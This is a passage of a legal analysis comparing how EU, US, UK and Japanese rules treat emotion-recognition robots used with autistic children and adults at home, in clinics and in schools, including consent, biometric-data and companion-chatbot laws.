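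Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a specific legal ground to process health data, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. A clinic that keeps the data under professional secrecy may therefore not need consent. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must authorise it when the child is under 16, though member states may lower this age limit to as low as 13. This rule gives parents no authority over an autistic adult.

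A system that the AI Act permits may still break the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks.

### One robot in three places

Suppose that a robot with a camera estimates whether a seven-year-old autistic boy is happy, bored or distressed, shows the result to an adult and adjusts a game. In an EU country in December 2026, the rules would be:

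| | Living room | Clinic | Special school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI Act allow emotion recognition? | Yes | Yes | Only for a medical or safety reason |
| Who must tell the boy about it under the AI Act? | Not his parents; possibly the maker | The clinic | The school, if an exception applies |
| Likely legal ground for health data | A parent's explicit consent | Health care or explicit consent | Explicit consent or a specific law |

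Parents who use an emotion-reading robot at home have no duties under the AI Act, and the GDPR exempts purely household activities. The robot's maker remains responsible for any data it receives. The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way that distorts a person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A robot that used a child's distress to sell an upgrade might break this rule, but one that kept the child playing too long probably would not, because the harm has to be significant.

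The clinic's robot may infer the boy's emotions, but the therapist is an employee, and the ban covers inferring employees' emotions at work. The guidelines on prohibited practices place care robots outside the ban, even if they incidentally detect staff, provided the clinic takes precautions. If the therapist wears a wristband to reassure the boy, the clinic should not let software infer the therapist's mood from it.

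The special school is not allowed to use the robot's "bored" label to decide what to teach next. It could still use the robot with emotion recognition turned off, because the robot can adjust the game to the boy's answers instead. An alarm for self-injury might fall under the safety exception, but the school would first have to consider less intrusive means, such as an assistant sitting nearby. If the school required the boy to practise with the robot at home, the Commission's example of the language app suggests that the ban would apply at home too.

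### The United States

American law has no general counterpart to the EU's ban. The main federal rule for robots that children use is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It covers online services, including connected toys, that target children under 13 or knowingly collect their data. Companies need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting this data.

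The FTC amended the rule in April 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Voiceprints, face templates and other biometric identifiers now count as personal information. Companies need separate consent for most disclosures of a child's data to others, and may not keep the data indefinitely. The FTC had also proposed covering data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, which would clearly have included emotion labels, but it left this out of the final rule. A label stored with a child's name or account may still count as information about that child.

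The amended rule lets a company process a recording of a child's voice without parental consent if the company uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. A company whose toy also analysed the recording for mood would appear to lose this exemption.

Some state laws go further. Since 2008, Illinois has required written permission to collect scans of face geometry or voiceprints, and people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Illinois law covers only data that can identify someone, so it may not cover software that measures a smile and keeps no face template. The law also excludes information captured from patients in health care settings. Texas and Washington have biometric laws too, but Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

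A second Illinois law, from August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states in therapy. It covers mental and behavioural health services, but it is less clear whether it covers speech therapy sessions that use a robot. Illinois therefore restricts the technology most in therapy, whereas the EU restricts it most in schools and workplaces and makes an exception for therapy.

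New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines emotion recognition more broadly than the EU does, covering analysis of text as well as voice and video, but does not restrict it. The law requires companions to remind users that they are not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and also makes chatbots remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Yang and colleagues criticise both states for concentrating on chatbots and overlooking the stronger attachment that a physical robot can create. In January 2026 a Californian senator introduced a bill to suspend sales of toys with companion chatbots for four years.

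### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no equivalent of the EU's ban. A British school that wanted to use software to classify pupils as engaged, bored or frustrated would mainly have to comply with data protection law, which closely resembles the GDPR. Children can consent to online services from the age of 13. Under a statutory code on children's privacy, online services that under-18s are likely to use should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. The code also covers connected toys. In 2022 the data protection regulator warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis, a technology it considered immature.

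In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people aged 16 or over can make their own decisions. Others must give a person all practicable help to decide before treating them as unable to do so, and may not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. Being the parent of an autistic adult therefore gives no right to consent to emotion recognition on the adult's behalf.

Yang and colleagues describe Japan's AI Promotion Act as favouring innovation and voluntary compliance. Japan's data protection law is stricter about disability. It generally requires consent before a business acquires information that a person has a disability, and the rules under it explicitly include developmental disabilities.

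### Gaps

The legal distinction between text and biometric data is hard to defend from the user's side. A companion chatbot that infers loneliness from a year of messages may reveal more about an autistic adult than a camera system that infers happiness from smiles, yet only the camera system would face the EU's duties for high-risk systems. One reason to treat them differently is that people can control their words more easily than their pulse, though people with alexithymia may reveal in writing feelings they have not identified themselves.

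Legal rules also protect a parent's permission better than a child's refusal. EU law on clinical studies of medical devices requires investigators to respect a child's explicit refusal if the child can form an opinion and assess the information given. No such rule applies to a robot used at home. Even in a clinical study, the wording may not protect a child with an intellectual disability who refuses by pulling off a wristband.

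The law also does little to help users when a company closes. Yang and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a right to repair companion robots, and the GDPR's right to take one's data elsewhere does not restore a robot's ability to talk.

### Would strict rules keep useful aids from autistic people?

Strict rules could hold back the responsive robots that Wrobel and colleagues hope for. Approval as a medical device costs money, and the companies in this market are small and often fail. If these companies stay out of schools, wealthier families can still buy robots for home, while children who depend on school support go without. Researchers would also find it harder to collect the evidence that could justify an exception.

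The loss today is smaller than this argument implies. Wrobel and colleagues themselves write that reliable emotion recognition for autistic children does not yet exist, and no larger trial has shown that it improves therapy. Schools can also still use robots without emotion recognition under the EU's ban.

The concern about evidence is more serious, but the AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A university could therefore test its own software in a special school, subject to data protection law and research ethics. The exemption is less certain to cover a team using a commercial face-analysis program, and it would not cover a company piloting a product in classrooms before launch.

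The rules do more harm to aids that autistic people control. A student who wants help reading a teacher's expression faces a different risk from a pupil whose school monitors his mood, although the teacher and classmates also have a claim not to have their faces analysed. The Commission has endorsed the purpose of such aids in its autism example. It could reduce the uncertainty by stating whether the aids need a CE mark as medical devices and what a student must do to protect the people whose faces the software reads.
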